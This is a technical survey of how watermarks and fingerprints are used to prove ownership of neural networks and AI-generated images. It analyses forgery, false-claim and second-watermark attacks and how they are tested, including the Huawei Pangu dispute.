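The filter gives different owners different parameters. In an example from the paper, a layer has 16 parameters, Alice's watermark is 1010 and Bob's is 0110:

| | Parameters Alice keeps | Parameters Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| After one round | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 15 |
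| After two rounds | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 3, 6, 11, 14 |

They share four parameters after the first round and none after the second. With real watermarks, the shared fraction should roughly halve in each round, which leaves about 6 percent after four rounds.

The judge hashes K to check that it produces b, then reads the bits from the network and requires at least 226 of the 256 (88.28 percent) to match. Alice can also include her name in the hash. If the judge requires a name, this would stop anyone else from reusing a disclosed key.

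To test forging, Yao and colleagues froze the weights of watermarked ResNet-18 networks and tried to claim them with new watermarks. Against Uchida's method and a more recent one, they fitted a key by gradient descent and matched all the bits. Against NeuralMark they tried ten random watermarks, which matched 48.56 percent of the bits on CIFAR-10 and 49.41 percent on CIFAR-100. Random guesses would do about as well against any 256-bit watermark, so the test is weak evidence that NeuralMark would resist a more determined forger. The case for NeuralMark depends on the argument that nobody can usefully calculate gradients through a hash.

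They also give a proof, which treats each bit of a forged watermark as a coin toss, independent of the network's bit, so that the two match half the time. But they may not be independent, because the watermark also determines which parameters the detector reads. For instance, if the parameters beside the first bit are unusually large, the average of the parameters that survive one round of filtering will tend to be higher when that bit is 1, and Bob could design a column of K to exploit this. Four rounds probably scramble the relationship too thoroughly for him to use, but neither the proof nor the experiment rules out such an attack.

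The second-embedding tests are more demanding. The attacker knew which layer carried the mark, trained the network for a new task and added a watermark of his own to the same layer. His mark always reached 100 percent. The table shows how much of the owner's mark remained when he gave his own up to 1,000 times the usual weight in training, on a network moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10:

| Method | Owner's bits still matching (%) |
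|---|---|
| NeuralMark | 100 |
| Uchida and colleagues | 53.90 |
| GreedyMark | 49.60 |
| VoteMark | 59.37 |

Higher learning rates did more damage to NeuralMark's watermark. At ten times the normal fine-tuning rate, 92.18 percent of the bits survived, still above the threshold, and accuracy fell by about two points. At 100 times the normal rate, on a network moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, only 60.54 percent survived, but accuracy dropped from about 72 to 51.88 percent.

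Bob's network therefore carries both marks at full strength. Yao and colleagues count this as a failed attack because Alice can produce a version with only her mark, while Bob can't produce one with only his. So the hash alone doesn't settle the dispute, since the judge still has to compare the two copies.

GreedyMark has no secret matrix for Bob to fit. It writes the watermark into parameters that it selects for their importance, and random forgeries matched only 50.70 and 52.85 percent of its bits. This supports the advice of Ratakonda and colleagues to limit what a claimant may choose, although GreedyMark was weak against second embeddings.

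### How long a random search takes

A hash still lets Bob try keys at random, as it did with pictures. If each bit matches half the time, the number of bits and the judge's threshold determine how long he needs. The first four rows below use a threshold of 75 percent, and the last uses NeuralMark's:

| Bits | Matches required | Chance for one random key | Expected search at 1,000 tries a second |
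|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 24 | 0.35 percent | under a second |
| 64 | 48 | 1 in 26,000 | 26 seconds |
| 128 | 96 | 1 in 156 million | 1.8 days |
| 256 | 192 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 130,000 years |
| 256 | 226 | about 10⁻³⁸ | 3 × 10²⁷ years |

Yao and colleagues put the chance in the last row at less than one in 2¹²⁸. Their formula gives about one in 2¹²⁶ for 226 matches, but either chance is too small for Bob to find a match in practice.

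A 32-bit mark offers practically no protection at this threshold, however good the hash is. The figures also depend on Bob having to test the whole mark at once.

### Fifty positions in a language model

The watermark in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has a much looser test. It marks a finished language model without retraining it. An attacker can often reorder or rescale a model's weights without changing its output, and doing so would scramble an ordinary weight watermark. Guo's group therefore starts from an invariant, a product of weight matrices that stays the same under such changes.

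The mark goes in the embedding table, which has a row of numbers for each word or word fragment the model knows. The owner picks 50 positions in the table and a secret reordering for each one. She then solves linear equations for new values, so that the reordered rows give zero when multiplied by the matrix computed from the invariant. The detector repeats the multiplication with her secret reorderings and with random ones. A position counts as a match if the secret reordering ranks in the best 20 percent.

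After fine-tuning, about 80 percent of the positions still pass. Guo and colleagues therefore require 30 matches out of 50, and calculate that the true mark would pass 99.96 percent of the time. In a version that gives each customer a different mark, the chance of wrongly matching any of 100,000 other customers is 0.007 percent.

That rate is low enough for tracing a leak, where the owner issued all the keys. But about one random key in 1.4 billion passes, so a claimant who could test 1,000 keys a second would find one in about 17 days. For the smallest model, Gemma-2B, the threshold drops to 28 matches, and the same search takes about 13 hours.

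Bob can probably search much faster, because the key contains a separate reordering for each position. A random reordering ranks in the best 20 percent one time in five, so he needs about five tries per position and about 250 for all 50. A hash that derived every position and reordering from a single seed would force him back to the 17-day search. Using 200 positions and requiring 120 matches, the same proportion, would reduce the chance of a random match to less than one in 10³⁴.

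Guo and colleagues discuss two ways for Bob to claim the model, though they don't consider a fitted key. He could embed a second mark, or he could work backwards from the marked model to a counterfeit original, much as Craver's attacker does with a picture. They argue that Alice's mark would remain detectable in both of Bob's files, and that the true owner is the one who can supply an unmarked original and a model with only one mark. They give no measurements for either attack.

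Their reply doesn't address whether Bob's mark appears in Alice's original, the test that produced the deadlock for images. In the single-owner version, Alice changes only a small part of the embedding table. If Bob fits his reorderings to rows she didn't change, his mark should also be detectable in her original, because those rows are identical there.

### A passport hidden by factorising

*SEAL* relies on hiding the passport instead of hashing it. It protects low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to customise a large model. The user leaves the model's weights W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to them:

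new weights = W + BA

B and A take up far less space than a whole model, so they are often shared on their own. In the 2025 scheme, Alice puts a fixed secret matrix C between them during training, so that the sum becomes W + BCA. She switches between C and a second passport, Cₚ, so that B and A work with both. She then factors C into C₁C₂ and publishes B′ = BC₁ and A′ = C₂A, which look like ordinary LoRA weights. Alice can recover C from them because she has kept B and A.

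According to the paper, recovering C proves nothing to a third party. Bob can choose almost any matrix D as his passport and calculate outer matrices that fit it, for example B′D⁻¹ and A′. If each matrix were a single number and the published product were 12, Alice might present 2 × 3 × 2 and Bob 4 × 1 × 3, and the product wouldn't show which factors came first.

*SEAL* therefore adds a second test. A claimant presents two passports. The first must reproduce the published weights, and switching to the second must hardly change the model's accuracy. Alice's two passports gave these average scores on a set of commonsense reasoning tasks:

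| Model | Published passport, C (%) | Second passport, Cₚ (%) | Gap allowed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 82.2 | 82.7 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.2 | 87.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 76.3 | 76.6 | 0.3 |

To simulate a forgery, the researchers blended Cₚ with an attacker's matrix. Accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker's matrix made up more than 60 percent of the blend. They conclude that Bob would need to know much of Cₚ, which Alice never publishes.

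But Bob needs only two passports that work with his own outer matrices, so he doesn't have to imitate Cₚ. The test requires the two passports to produce different weights but sets no minimum difference, so he can present D and 1.001 × D. The first reproduces the published weights exactly. The second makes the adjustment 0.1 percent larger, which should barely change the accuracy.

A hash would help here. If a standard generator had to produce both passports from one key, Bob could still calculate outer matrices to suit the first passport, but the second would be an unrelated random matrix and would almost certainly ruin the model's accuracy. Alice could easily meet this requirement because she trains B and A after generating the passports.

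### An unpredictable generator that anyone can reverse

A watermark that looks random doesn't necessarily come from a one-way function. Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking*, generate theirs with the logistic map, a simple formula whose output jumps about unpredictably:

next x = r · x · (1 − x)

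The scheme multiplies the sequence by a small number ε and adds the result to the weights of one layer. The secret consists of r, the starting value of x, and ε. To verify the mark, the verifier subtracts a reference set of weights from the model's weights and recovers the three numbers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best guesses. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the algorithm returned 3.911, 0.497 and 0.0112; the true values were 3.9, 0.5 and 0.01.

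The owner's test therefore shows that the generator can be reversed. Bob doesn't need to reverse it if he is allowed to supply the reference weights. He can pick three numbers of his own, subtract the sequence they generate from the published weights, and call the difference his original, which is the simplest form of Craver's attack. Sangeeth and colleagues tested false claims only by looking for their own mark in a network marked with other numbers, and they correctly did not find it.

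### What DeepTracer's test measured

*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of its trigger-set method against what it calls watermark ambiguity attacks. The method aims to survive copying of the kind that Lee and colleagues tested. Each trigger image combines four shrunken pictures from different classes, such as an aeroplane, a cat, a horse and a truck, and the network learns to label the result "frog". A thief who copies the network's handling of the ordinary classes tends to copy this response too.

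In the test, the attacker had the owner's training data. He used 20 percent of it to embed his own mark and the other 80 percent to query the owner's network and train a copy. The final copies gave the chosen labels at these rates:

| Mark | Fashion-MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's | 11.16 | 9.79 | 0.89 |
| Owner's | 100 | 95.15 | 100 |

This attack combines copying with an attempt to embed a second watermark. The attacker trains a new network instead of fitting evidence to fixed weights, so the results don't measure resistance to an ambiguity attack under the 2003 definition.

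The first two collections have ten classes and the third has 100, so the attacker's scores are what guessing would give, and his mark was essentially absent from the copies. The owner's mark clearly survives copying, but the test doesn't show that it would defeat someone who adds his own mark afterwards, as Lee and colleagues did with other schemes.

More simply, Bob could make his own combined images, run them through Alice's original network and keep the ones that get a label he likes. His set would score 100 percent without any change to the weights, far above the 20 percent that the judge requires. Yang and colleagues also filter their combined images, selecting 2,000 that get the target label from the marked network and from a trial copy, but not from an unmarked network.

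A calculation like the one for random bits would be misleading here, because all the images have the same target label and the claimant has selected them for success. If the 2,000 labels were instead independent random choices from ten classes, the chance of matching 20 percent would be about one in 10⁴⁰.

Requiring a hash to choose the source pictures and the target label would prevent this selection, but it would also prevent the owner from selecting. In one of the paper's experiments on stolen copies, selection raised the success rate of the owner's mark from 94.61 to 98.75 percent, so she would lose little without it.

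## Dated claims and false accusations against independent models, 2023–2026

A hash limits the evidence that Bob can fit to Alice's finished network, but a reliable date can defeat any fitted evidence, because Bob can't start fitting it until he has her network. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built this use of dates into a general procedure for disputes over models. They then showed that the procedure doesn't protect innocent developers from an accuser who prepares evidence before the developers' models exist.

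### How the judge uses the date

Before releasing a model, the owner commits to her name, the model and a trigger set, and gets a timestamp for the commitment. If she later accuses someone of theft, the judge checks that

1. her own model gives enough of the chosen labels,
2. the suspect's model does too,
3. the commitment matches the name, model and trigger set she has presented, and
4. her commitment is older than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

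The judge accepts the accusation only if all four checks succeed. Adelsbach and Sadeghi had proposed much the same rule for images in 2003. According to Liu and colleagues, most schemes for models did not explicitly require a timestamp, and some did not mention commitments.

Suppose Bob copies Alice's model and fits a trigger set to it. The outcome depends on when she registers:

| Date | Alice registers before release | Alice registers late |
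|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Alice registers her model and trigger set | |
| 1 April | Alice releases the model | Alice releases the model |
| 2 April | Bob fits his own images to it | Bob fits his own images to it |
| 3 April | Bob registers his copy and images | Bob registers his copy and images |
| 1 May | | Alice registers her model and trigger set |
| Hearing | Both trigger sets work, and Alice has the older date | Both trigger sets work, and Bob has the older date |

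The rule therefore favours the thief if Alice registers late. If she never registers, the fourth check doesn't protect her, because she has no date to compare with his.

This weakness matters in practice because Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp. Bob may not even need a copy of an unregistered model. If the model runs as an online service, he can send it altered pictures until he has a set that it labels as he wants, then present his own model that gives the same labels.

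### Evidence prepared before the model exists

Suppose Bob registers a claim in January, and Alice trains a model from scratch in June and registers it properly. If Bob then accuses her, his registration does have the earlier date. Liu and colleagues call this accusation a false claim. Making one is harder than fitting evidence to a finished model, because Bob has to prepare his images without knowing the weights or design of Alice's model and without being able to query it.

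He uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. An image that fools one network often fools others trained separately for the same task. To attack the trigger-set scheme of Adi and colleagues, Bob does the following:

1. He trains a main network and several others on data similar to what Alice is likely to use.
2. He takes 100 pictures and adjusts their pixels in 100 small steps, so that all his networks become more likely to mislabel them.
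3. He records the wrong label that his main network gives each altered picture.
4. He commits to the main network and the pictures, gets a timestamp and waits.

At each step he tries to increase

loss of the main network + average loss of the other networks

where the loss measures how far a network is from giving the true label. Unlike an honest owner, Bob doesn't train his network to give the chosen labels, so nothing connects them to his network in particular. If a scheme requires him to choose the wrong labels in advance, he adjusts the pictures to reduce the loss for those labels instead.

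Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes, 11 of them watermarks and five of them fingerprints. To fingerprint a model, the owner looks for inputs on which the finished model behaves distinctively. This leaves the model unchanged, so its accuracy does not suffer. (In the 1990s, fingerprints were hidden serial numbers.) Some fingerprints already consist of adversarial examples, selected to fool the owner's model and its copies but not independent models. To make a false accusation, Bob only has to drop the requirement that the examples not fool independent models.

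All 16 schemes test a suspect's model by running it on inputs from the accuser, and Liu and colleagues argue that this makes them all vulnerable. Their argument does not cover weight watermarks, which a judge reads directly from the model's parameters.

### What the false claims scored

The experiments covered six schemes. In the tests on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the accuser and the suspect used different network designs and separate halves of the data. The experiments also targeted Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that detects facial features. The accuser in that attack trained on CelebA, a public collection of face pictures, and knew nothing about Amazon's model or its training data.

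Liu and colleagues considered three ways of setting the judge's threshold. The lenient one is the highest score that an independent model gets on honest evidence. The strict one is the lowest score among copies derived from the owner's model. The third is midway between them, and they consider it the most sensible in practice. The CIFAR-10 results, in percent, were:

| Scheme | Lenient threshold | Middle threshold | Strict threshold | False claim |
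|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues' trigger set | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| EWE, a watermark tied to features of ordinary data | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| A trigger set made with a secret encoder | 23.0 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| DAWN, which gives customers a few wrong answers | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| A fingerprint of adversarial examples | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| Dataset inference, a test for the owner's training data | 90.0 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100.0 |

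(The scores for dataset inference are normalised effect sizes, not shares of matching labels.)

Across 18 tests, covering six schemes on three targets, the false claims passed the lenient and middle thresholds every time and the strict threshold 15 times. The three exceptions were DAWN on CIFAR-10 and the secret-encoder scheme on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The output of Amazon's service matched about 68 percent of the accuser's labels, enough to pass the strict threshold for all five schemes that count labels. The false claim against the service also succeeded under dataset inference.

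The 18 successes are not independent of one another, because the same kind of altered picture worked against three of the schemes and a second kind worked against two more. The schemes therefore differ mainly in where their thresholds lie. Some of those thresholds are also poor tests of an attack. With dataset inference, independent models scored higher than copies on all three targets, so the method would have accused innocent developers even with honest evidence. On the face pictures, EWE's copies kept only 2.0 percent of the chosen labels, while an independent model matched 3.7 percent. Without these four tests, the false claims still passed the strict threshold in 11 of the remaining 14.

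The attack also takes little compute. For CIFAR-10, training ten helper networks took about three hours, and preparing the pictures then took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. Bob can use the same pictures against any number of later models. His own network can also be less accurate than the one he claims: a network with 75 percent accuracy was enough to pass every middle threshold against a suspect with 86.3 percent.

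The false accuser needs data that resemble the suspect model's training data. Liu and colleagues did not test the attack without such data, and they accept that it may fail against models trained on rare or private collections, which are often the most valuable.

### Why a better threshold is not enough

As with images, a high threshold protects innocent developers but makes it easier for a thief to escape detection by damaging the watermark. This need not be a serious problem when the accuser is honest. In Adi and colleagues' scheme, independent models matched at most 10 percent of the labels and copies matched at least 48 percent, so any threshold between those figures would have classified all of them correctly.

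The false claim scored 94.3 percent, almost twice the score of the lowest-scoring copy, so any threshold high enough to reject the claim would also have rejected that copy. In the secret-encoder scheme, the copies kept every label, so a judge could have rejected the false claim by requiring a perfect match. But then a thief could escape detection by changing the model's answer to just one of the 100 pictures.

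### Checking or replacing the accuser's evidence

The problem arises because the accuser chooses the pictures and the judge can't see how. A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the rules would not help with a trigger set, because it can't show that the pictures weren't already rigged when the calculation began. For fingerprints, the proof would have to cover the training of the accuser's model, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

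Liu and colleagues suggest a more practical check, in which the judge trains several independent models and tries the accuser's pictures on them. If those models look stolen too, the judge rejects the claim. In Adi and colleagues' scheme, an honest trigger set should score around 10 percent or less on the independent models, while Bob's trigger set should score nearly as high on them as on Alice's model. The check looks promising because it compares the suspect with models known to be innocent, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

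Bob could try to get around the check by filing many disputes to learn how the judge's models behave, then preparing pictures that fool other models but not the judge's. The judge would therefore have to limit disputes or charge for them. The check also depends on Alice having registered first. Otherwise, Bob can query her model directly and find pictures that fool only that model, and the judge's models will appear to confirm his claim.

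Alternatively, the judge could choose the trigger set. For a watermark, every owner would have to contact the judge before release, even though few models lead to a dispute. The judge would then be a trusted party like the one that handled every picture in the signature schemes of 2003. For a fingerprint, the owner could register only her name and model, and the judge could make the test inputs if a dispute arose. The method doesn't work for DAWN, whose trigger set comes from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, where an accuser can manipulate the training data in advance.

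Alice could also make her own model harder to fool by training it on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the false claim's score from 94.3 to 32.5 percent, but it also lowered her model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 percent. Such training typically takes three to 30 times as long. The reduced score is still above the middle threshold of 29 for Adi and colleagues' scheme, although Liu and colleagues say the training can be effective. Bob could also make larger changes to his pictures, at the risk that the judge would notice them. It also seems unfair to make innocent developers accept lower accuracy and longer training to defend themselves against false claims.

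### A fingerprint with a fixed target

In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to make fingerprints resistant to false claims. Many fingerprints compare how two models respond to the same inputs and treat similar responses as a sign of copying. An accuser can exploit this by slightly changing pictures so that their own model becomes more confident of the correct answers. Independent models then tend to become confident too, so their responses look alike.

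They tried this on three earlier methods and got mixed results, though they concluded that all three were vulnerable. With ModelDiff, the distance between independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093 on pictures of dogs, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. With Zest, it fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still 20 percent above the average for copies. SAC's results hardly changed, but it was already poor at telling independent models from copies.

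In their own method, the owner first registers a 256-bit target, such as a small black-and-white logo, then adds faint noise to a set of pictures until her model's responses encode the target. One version, FIT-ModelDiff, computes each bit by comparing the model's outputs for a picture with and without the noise. The bit is +1 if the outputs' cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they agree, is at least 0.924, and −1 otherwise. The other version, FIT-LIME, divides a picture into 256 rectangles and calculates how hiding each one affects the model's certainty.

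The verifier allows up to 31.6 percent of the bits to be wrong, so at least 176 of the 256 must match. If every bit were a coin toss, an unrelated model would pass about once in a billion trials. That calculation applies to randomly chosen pictures and does not cover those an accuser has optimised to fool many models.

Both versions recognised all 48 reused models, including fine-tuned, pruned and retrained copies, and raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models. Five earlier methods that also need only a model's outputs raised false alarms in 4.0 to 39.6 percent of those comparisons. However, many of the comparisons were between a flower classifier and a dog classifier, which are easier to tell apart than two models trained for the same task.

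Shao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest accuser who included independent models when optimising the pictures, much as Liu and colleagues had done. The error rates on other independent models hardly changed, and all stayed above the threshold. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed target, because adversarial examples aimed at a particular answer usually transfer less well to other models.

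A fixed target can't fully explain the result, because Liu and colleagues' attacks on EWE and DAWN also aimed at labels chosen in advance and still matched 69.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 87.6 percent on ImageNet. Those labels were ordinary classes that every classifier in the test had been trained to recognise. An arbitrary 256-bit pattern has no meaning shared across models, which probably makes it much harder to transfer. But Shao and colleagues have no formal proof of resistance, and the margin is smaller when the verifier sees only a model's top answer. Independent models then had average bit error rates of 36.9 and 39.9 percent, compared with about 50 percent when the full outputs were available.

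The method also depends on registration, and no suitable institution for this exists yet. The method normally fits pictures to a finished model, so Bob could do the same to Alice's model if she had not registered it. This would take him less than 36 minutes, even for the largest image network in the timing tests.

### Tests for language models

Shao and colleagues tried their method on GPT-2 and BERT, two small language models, but reported no test of false claims on either model. Most later methods for larger models assume that the accuser is honest.

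*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an ownership test that uses multiple-choice questions. The owner picks an answer that her model considers unlikely and adds text to the question until the model chooses it. She then counts how often a suspect model chooses the same answers. Across four model families, a derived model outscored an independent one about 98.6 percent of the time on average. Very strong changes to the questions also affected independent models, so Wu and colleagues tell the owner to stop early, but a dishonest accuser would have an incentive to continue.

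Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, compare the suspect with public reference models as well as the owner's. They collect the suspect's answers to a set of prompts and calculate how probable each word would be under the owner's model and under the references. They count the suspect as derived only if it is closer to the owner's model, relative to the references. The method detected between 54.2 and 100 percent of derived models, depending on the source model, with the false-alarm rate set at 3 percent. The references serve partly the same purpose as the judge's independent models, but an accuser who could choose them might pick ones that make the suspect look guilty. A false-alarm rate of 3 percent is also high for an accusation of theft.

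*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) acknowledges in its ethics statement that someone could use its method to claim another developer's model, but argues that a court would also want training records, computing logs or electricity bills. Such records would help the real developer against a false claimant, though they need checking too. Liu and colleagues discuss proof-of-learning, in which an owner saves intermediate versions of a model so that a judge can repeat the training. Other researchers found a way to produce a valid record with less work than the original training.

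### The accusation against Huawei

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community publicly accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE, a language model released on 30 June, from one of Alibaba's models. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) claimed that Huawei had made it from Qwen-2.5 14B by upcycling, which means using a trained model as the starting point for a larger one made of many specialised parts.

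Yoon and colleagues based their fingerprint on the attention matrices, the tables of weights that a language model uses to relate words to one another. Each layer has four. They calculated the standard deviation of each matrix, which gave four sequences with one value per layer, and correlated the sequences of the two models. The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found similar patterns in other weights, and in a model that its developers had openly upcycled.

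zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, reported that the accusers also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July. It denied that the model was "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and said it had developed and trained the model independently (The Star, 2025, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged using open-source code for some basic components. That would explain the copyright notice but would not show where the weights came from. The Decoder reported that the accusers' analysis had disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy remained.

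The correlation is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove copying. Yoon and colleagues set no threshold in advance and didn't estimate how often independent models would score as high. Each sequence contains only a few dozen numbers, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so a high correlation is weaker evidence than the billions of underlying weights might suggest. Part of the argument is also circular. Huawei said it had trained the model on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the accusers cite the pattern's survival through that training as evidence that their fingerprint is robust, which assumes that the model came from Qwen.

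Later tests of the same fingerprint gave mixed results. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports that it classified 99.6 percent of cases correctly on a standard benchmark. Yang and colleagues found that it detected 83 to 92 percent of derived models with 3 percent false alarms. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested it in a study of more than 110 pairs of models. It gave scores of at least 0.999 to nine pairs of a base model and a further-trained version, but its scores for independent models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series. Huawei's 0.927 is below those nine scores. Upcycling and very long training might explain the difference, but so might independent development.

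Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu Pro MoE among models of "unclear origin" and warn against using their own method to make direct accusations. That method compares the tables that turn words into numbers. It calculates the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's. If the models share starting weights, the rotation should be close to no change at all or to a simple reordering of the columns. Otherwise it should look random. With n columns, the chance of an accidental match is at most about

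n! × exp(−c²/2)

where c measures how close the rotation is to the best reordering, and the factor n! allows for all the reorderings the method could have chosen. In one test they replaced a small Qwen model's table with zeros and retrained it with a different vocabulary. With 896 columns, c reached 325.9, so the chance was about one in 10²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

This kind of evidence should be much harder to prepare in advance than a trigger set. Alice's model starts from random weights, so Bob can't register a match for them before she draws them. If she used a common random seed, he might guess it, and Zhang and Goldstein count models with the same starting weights as related. But the judge needs access to the suspect's weights, as with a weight watermark.

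A match between two sets of weights does not show who copied whom. In the Huawei case, the order of release is clear because Alibaba published Qwen2.5 in September 2024.

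## Second watermarks on AI-generated images

Companies that run image generators put watermarks in the pictures they produce. Dong, Shuai and colleagues say in *WMCopier* (2025) that the hidden message usually identifies the model. Stability AI's, for example, reads "StableDiffusionV1". Cao, Li and colleagues report in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) that China requires watermarks in AI-generated content and that the European Union's AI Act calls for machine-readable marks. Such a watermark is evidence about which service made a picture, but it doesn't identify the person who typed the prompt or establish who owns the result.

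In the earlier disputes, Alice and Bob both claimed the picture. An image-generation service may be just as keen to disown one, such as a fake news photograph. If Bob adds another service's mark to a picture, people may no longer be able to tell where it came from. He can also copy a service's mark into a picture made elsewhere, and that service may then get the blame for it. Bob has more marked pictures to work from than in the earlier disputes, because a popular service marks huge numbers of pictures that anyone can collect.

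An image can also carry two genuine marks. Someone may generate a picture with one service and retouch it with another, and if both services mark their output, the result may carry both marks. A judge who finds two marks therefore can't assume that one is forged, and needs to know what each service did to the picture and in what order.

### Marking a picture twice

In *Attention to Neural Plagiarism*, Zou, Gong and Wang (2026) define an ambiguity attack on an image as making a near-identical copy in which a new watermark replaces the old one. Because the image changes, this is closer to a second embedding than to an ambiguity attack in the 2003 sense. Zou and colleagues consider creation dates the only practical defence, but say people often don't record them.

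Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, measured how much a second watermark damages the first. They marked images with each of eight methods, then added a second mark with its own random message. Two of the eight methods work only while an image is being generated, so they could not supply the second mark. The other six could, which gave 96 combinations across two image collections.

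The second watermark nearly always worked. The detector read about 99 percent of its bits correctly when the two marks came from different methods, and 78 to 99 percent when they came from the same method.

The first mark's survival varied much more. In the test below, a program guessed which method had marked each picture and chose the second mark based on that guess. The last column gives the share of pictures in which the detector still found the first mark, with the false-alarm rate set at 1 percent.

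| First mark | Bits correct before (%) | Bits correct after (%) | First mark still detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 99.9 | 51.4 | 2.9 |
| Stable Signature (built in) | 98.1 | 53.5 | 3.9 |
| Video Seal | 99.8 | 52.0 | 4.6 |
| StegaStamp | 99.8 | 59.2 | 22.2 |
| Tree-Ring (built in) | no message | no message | 28.0 |
| ZoDiac | no message | no message | 46.4 |
| WAM | 99.9 | 70.7 | 86.2 |
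| RoSteALS | 99.4 | 74.9 | 99.2 |

An unmarked picture scores about 50 percent. With the first three methods, then, the second mark replaced the first, and a judge would normally find only Bob's. With WAM and RoSteALS, the judge would usually still detect the first mark and might have to weigh both.

Bulychev and colleagues conclude that whoever marks a picture last can plausibly claim to be its author, but this is less convincing for WAM and RoSteALS. They count the first message as lost because fewer than about 90 percent of its bits are right, and error correction typically fails below that level. By that standard Bob's message is lost too, since only 78 percent of its bits were right with WAM and 83 percent with RoSteALS. With WAM, the detector found his mark in 69 percent of pictures, a lower rate than for the mark he was trying to replace.

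A partly overwritten mark can still produce a deadlock. Many of these methods have no secret key, so both sides may compare their messages with the same string of bits extracted from the picture. Suppose two 100-bit messages agree in 50 places by chance, and the second mark overwrites half of the other 50. The string then matches each message in 75 places. A random string would match a given message that closely only about once in 3.5 million tries, so both claims would pass even a strict test. A copy that carries only the first mark would settle the dispute, as it does for a second embedding in a model. The customer who first downloaded the picture may have such a copy, but a newspaper that finds the picture online probably doesn't.

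*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 26 added marks over 32 first marks, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. Marks from different methods mostly coexisted, although some methods erased weaker ones. PIMoG, for instance, erased an older mark that did little damage to PIMoG in return. Using the same method twice usually erased the first mark. *The Self-Re-Watermarking Trap* (Senthuran, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that reusing an encoder stops the original detector from reading the first message, without visibly damaging the picture.

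Abud and colleagues found that watermarking methods that use a secret key can survive a second watermark made with a different key. But *FiLM-CAM* (2026) reports that repeated watermarking sharply reduced both image quality and bit accuracy, even with a new key each time.

The findings on built-in marks seem to conflict because of one method of adding a second mark. Abud and colleagues call built-in marks practically immune to marks added later, with one exception that carries only 10 bits. In Bulychev and colleagues' tests, five of the six added marks had little effect on them. The sixth, which rebuilds the picture with an image generator rather than just adding a faint pattern, reduced detection almost to zero when the attacker knew which method had made the first mark.

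Replacing a mark can be useful to an honest issuer. In *TrustMark*, Bui, Agarwal and Collomosse (2023) marked pictures repeatedly and could still read the newest message, whether or not they had removed the old one first. To keep other people from doing the same, a service can refuse to mark any picture in which its detector already finds a mark, as *WaterVIB* (2026) proposes. This stops Bob from using the service's tool, but not from running a published one on his own computer. The service would also turn away an honest customer if its detector gave a false alarm.

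### Copying a service's mark

The original copy attack estimated a mark by filtering a single picture. Dong and colleagues instead trained an image generator on a collection of the service's watermarked pictures, 5,000 in the main tests, so that it learned to reproduce the mark. They then used the generator to rework unmarked pictures slightly. Their attacker doesn't know the key or the watermarking method and never queries the detector.

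The detectors read an average of 94.6 percent of the copied message correctly across four published methods. Dong and colleagues also tested Amazon's Titan image generator, which has a public detector. They forged its watermark on four sets of 100 pictures, and the detector accepted 99 or 100 percent of each set, mostly with its highest confidence rating. It had accepted 28 to 42 percent of the forgeries made with an earlier copying method.

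The researchers reported the problem to Amazon, which said that an update on 28 March 2025 had made detection more robust. They give no success rate against the updated system, so their figures may not apply to Amazon's current detector.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Watermarks Leak*, forged watermarks using only one marked picture and report a 51 percent improvement in forgery accuracy over earlier methods. They think robustness makes this possible, because a method that survives compression and noise has to spread its message more widely or make it stronger, and an ordinary image-recognition network can then pick up the pattern. If they are right, making a watermark harder to remove may also make it easier to copy.

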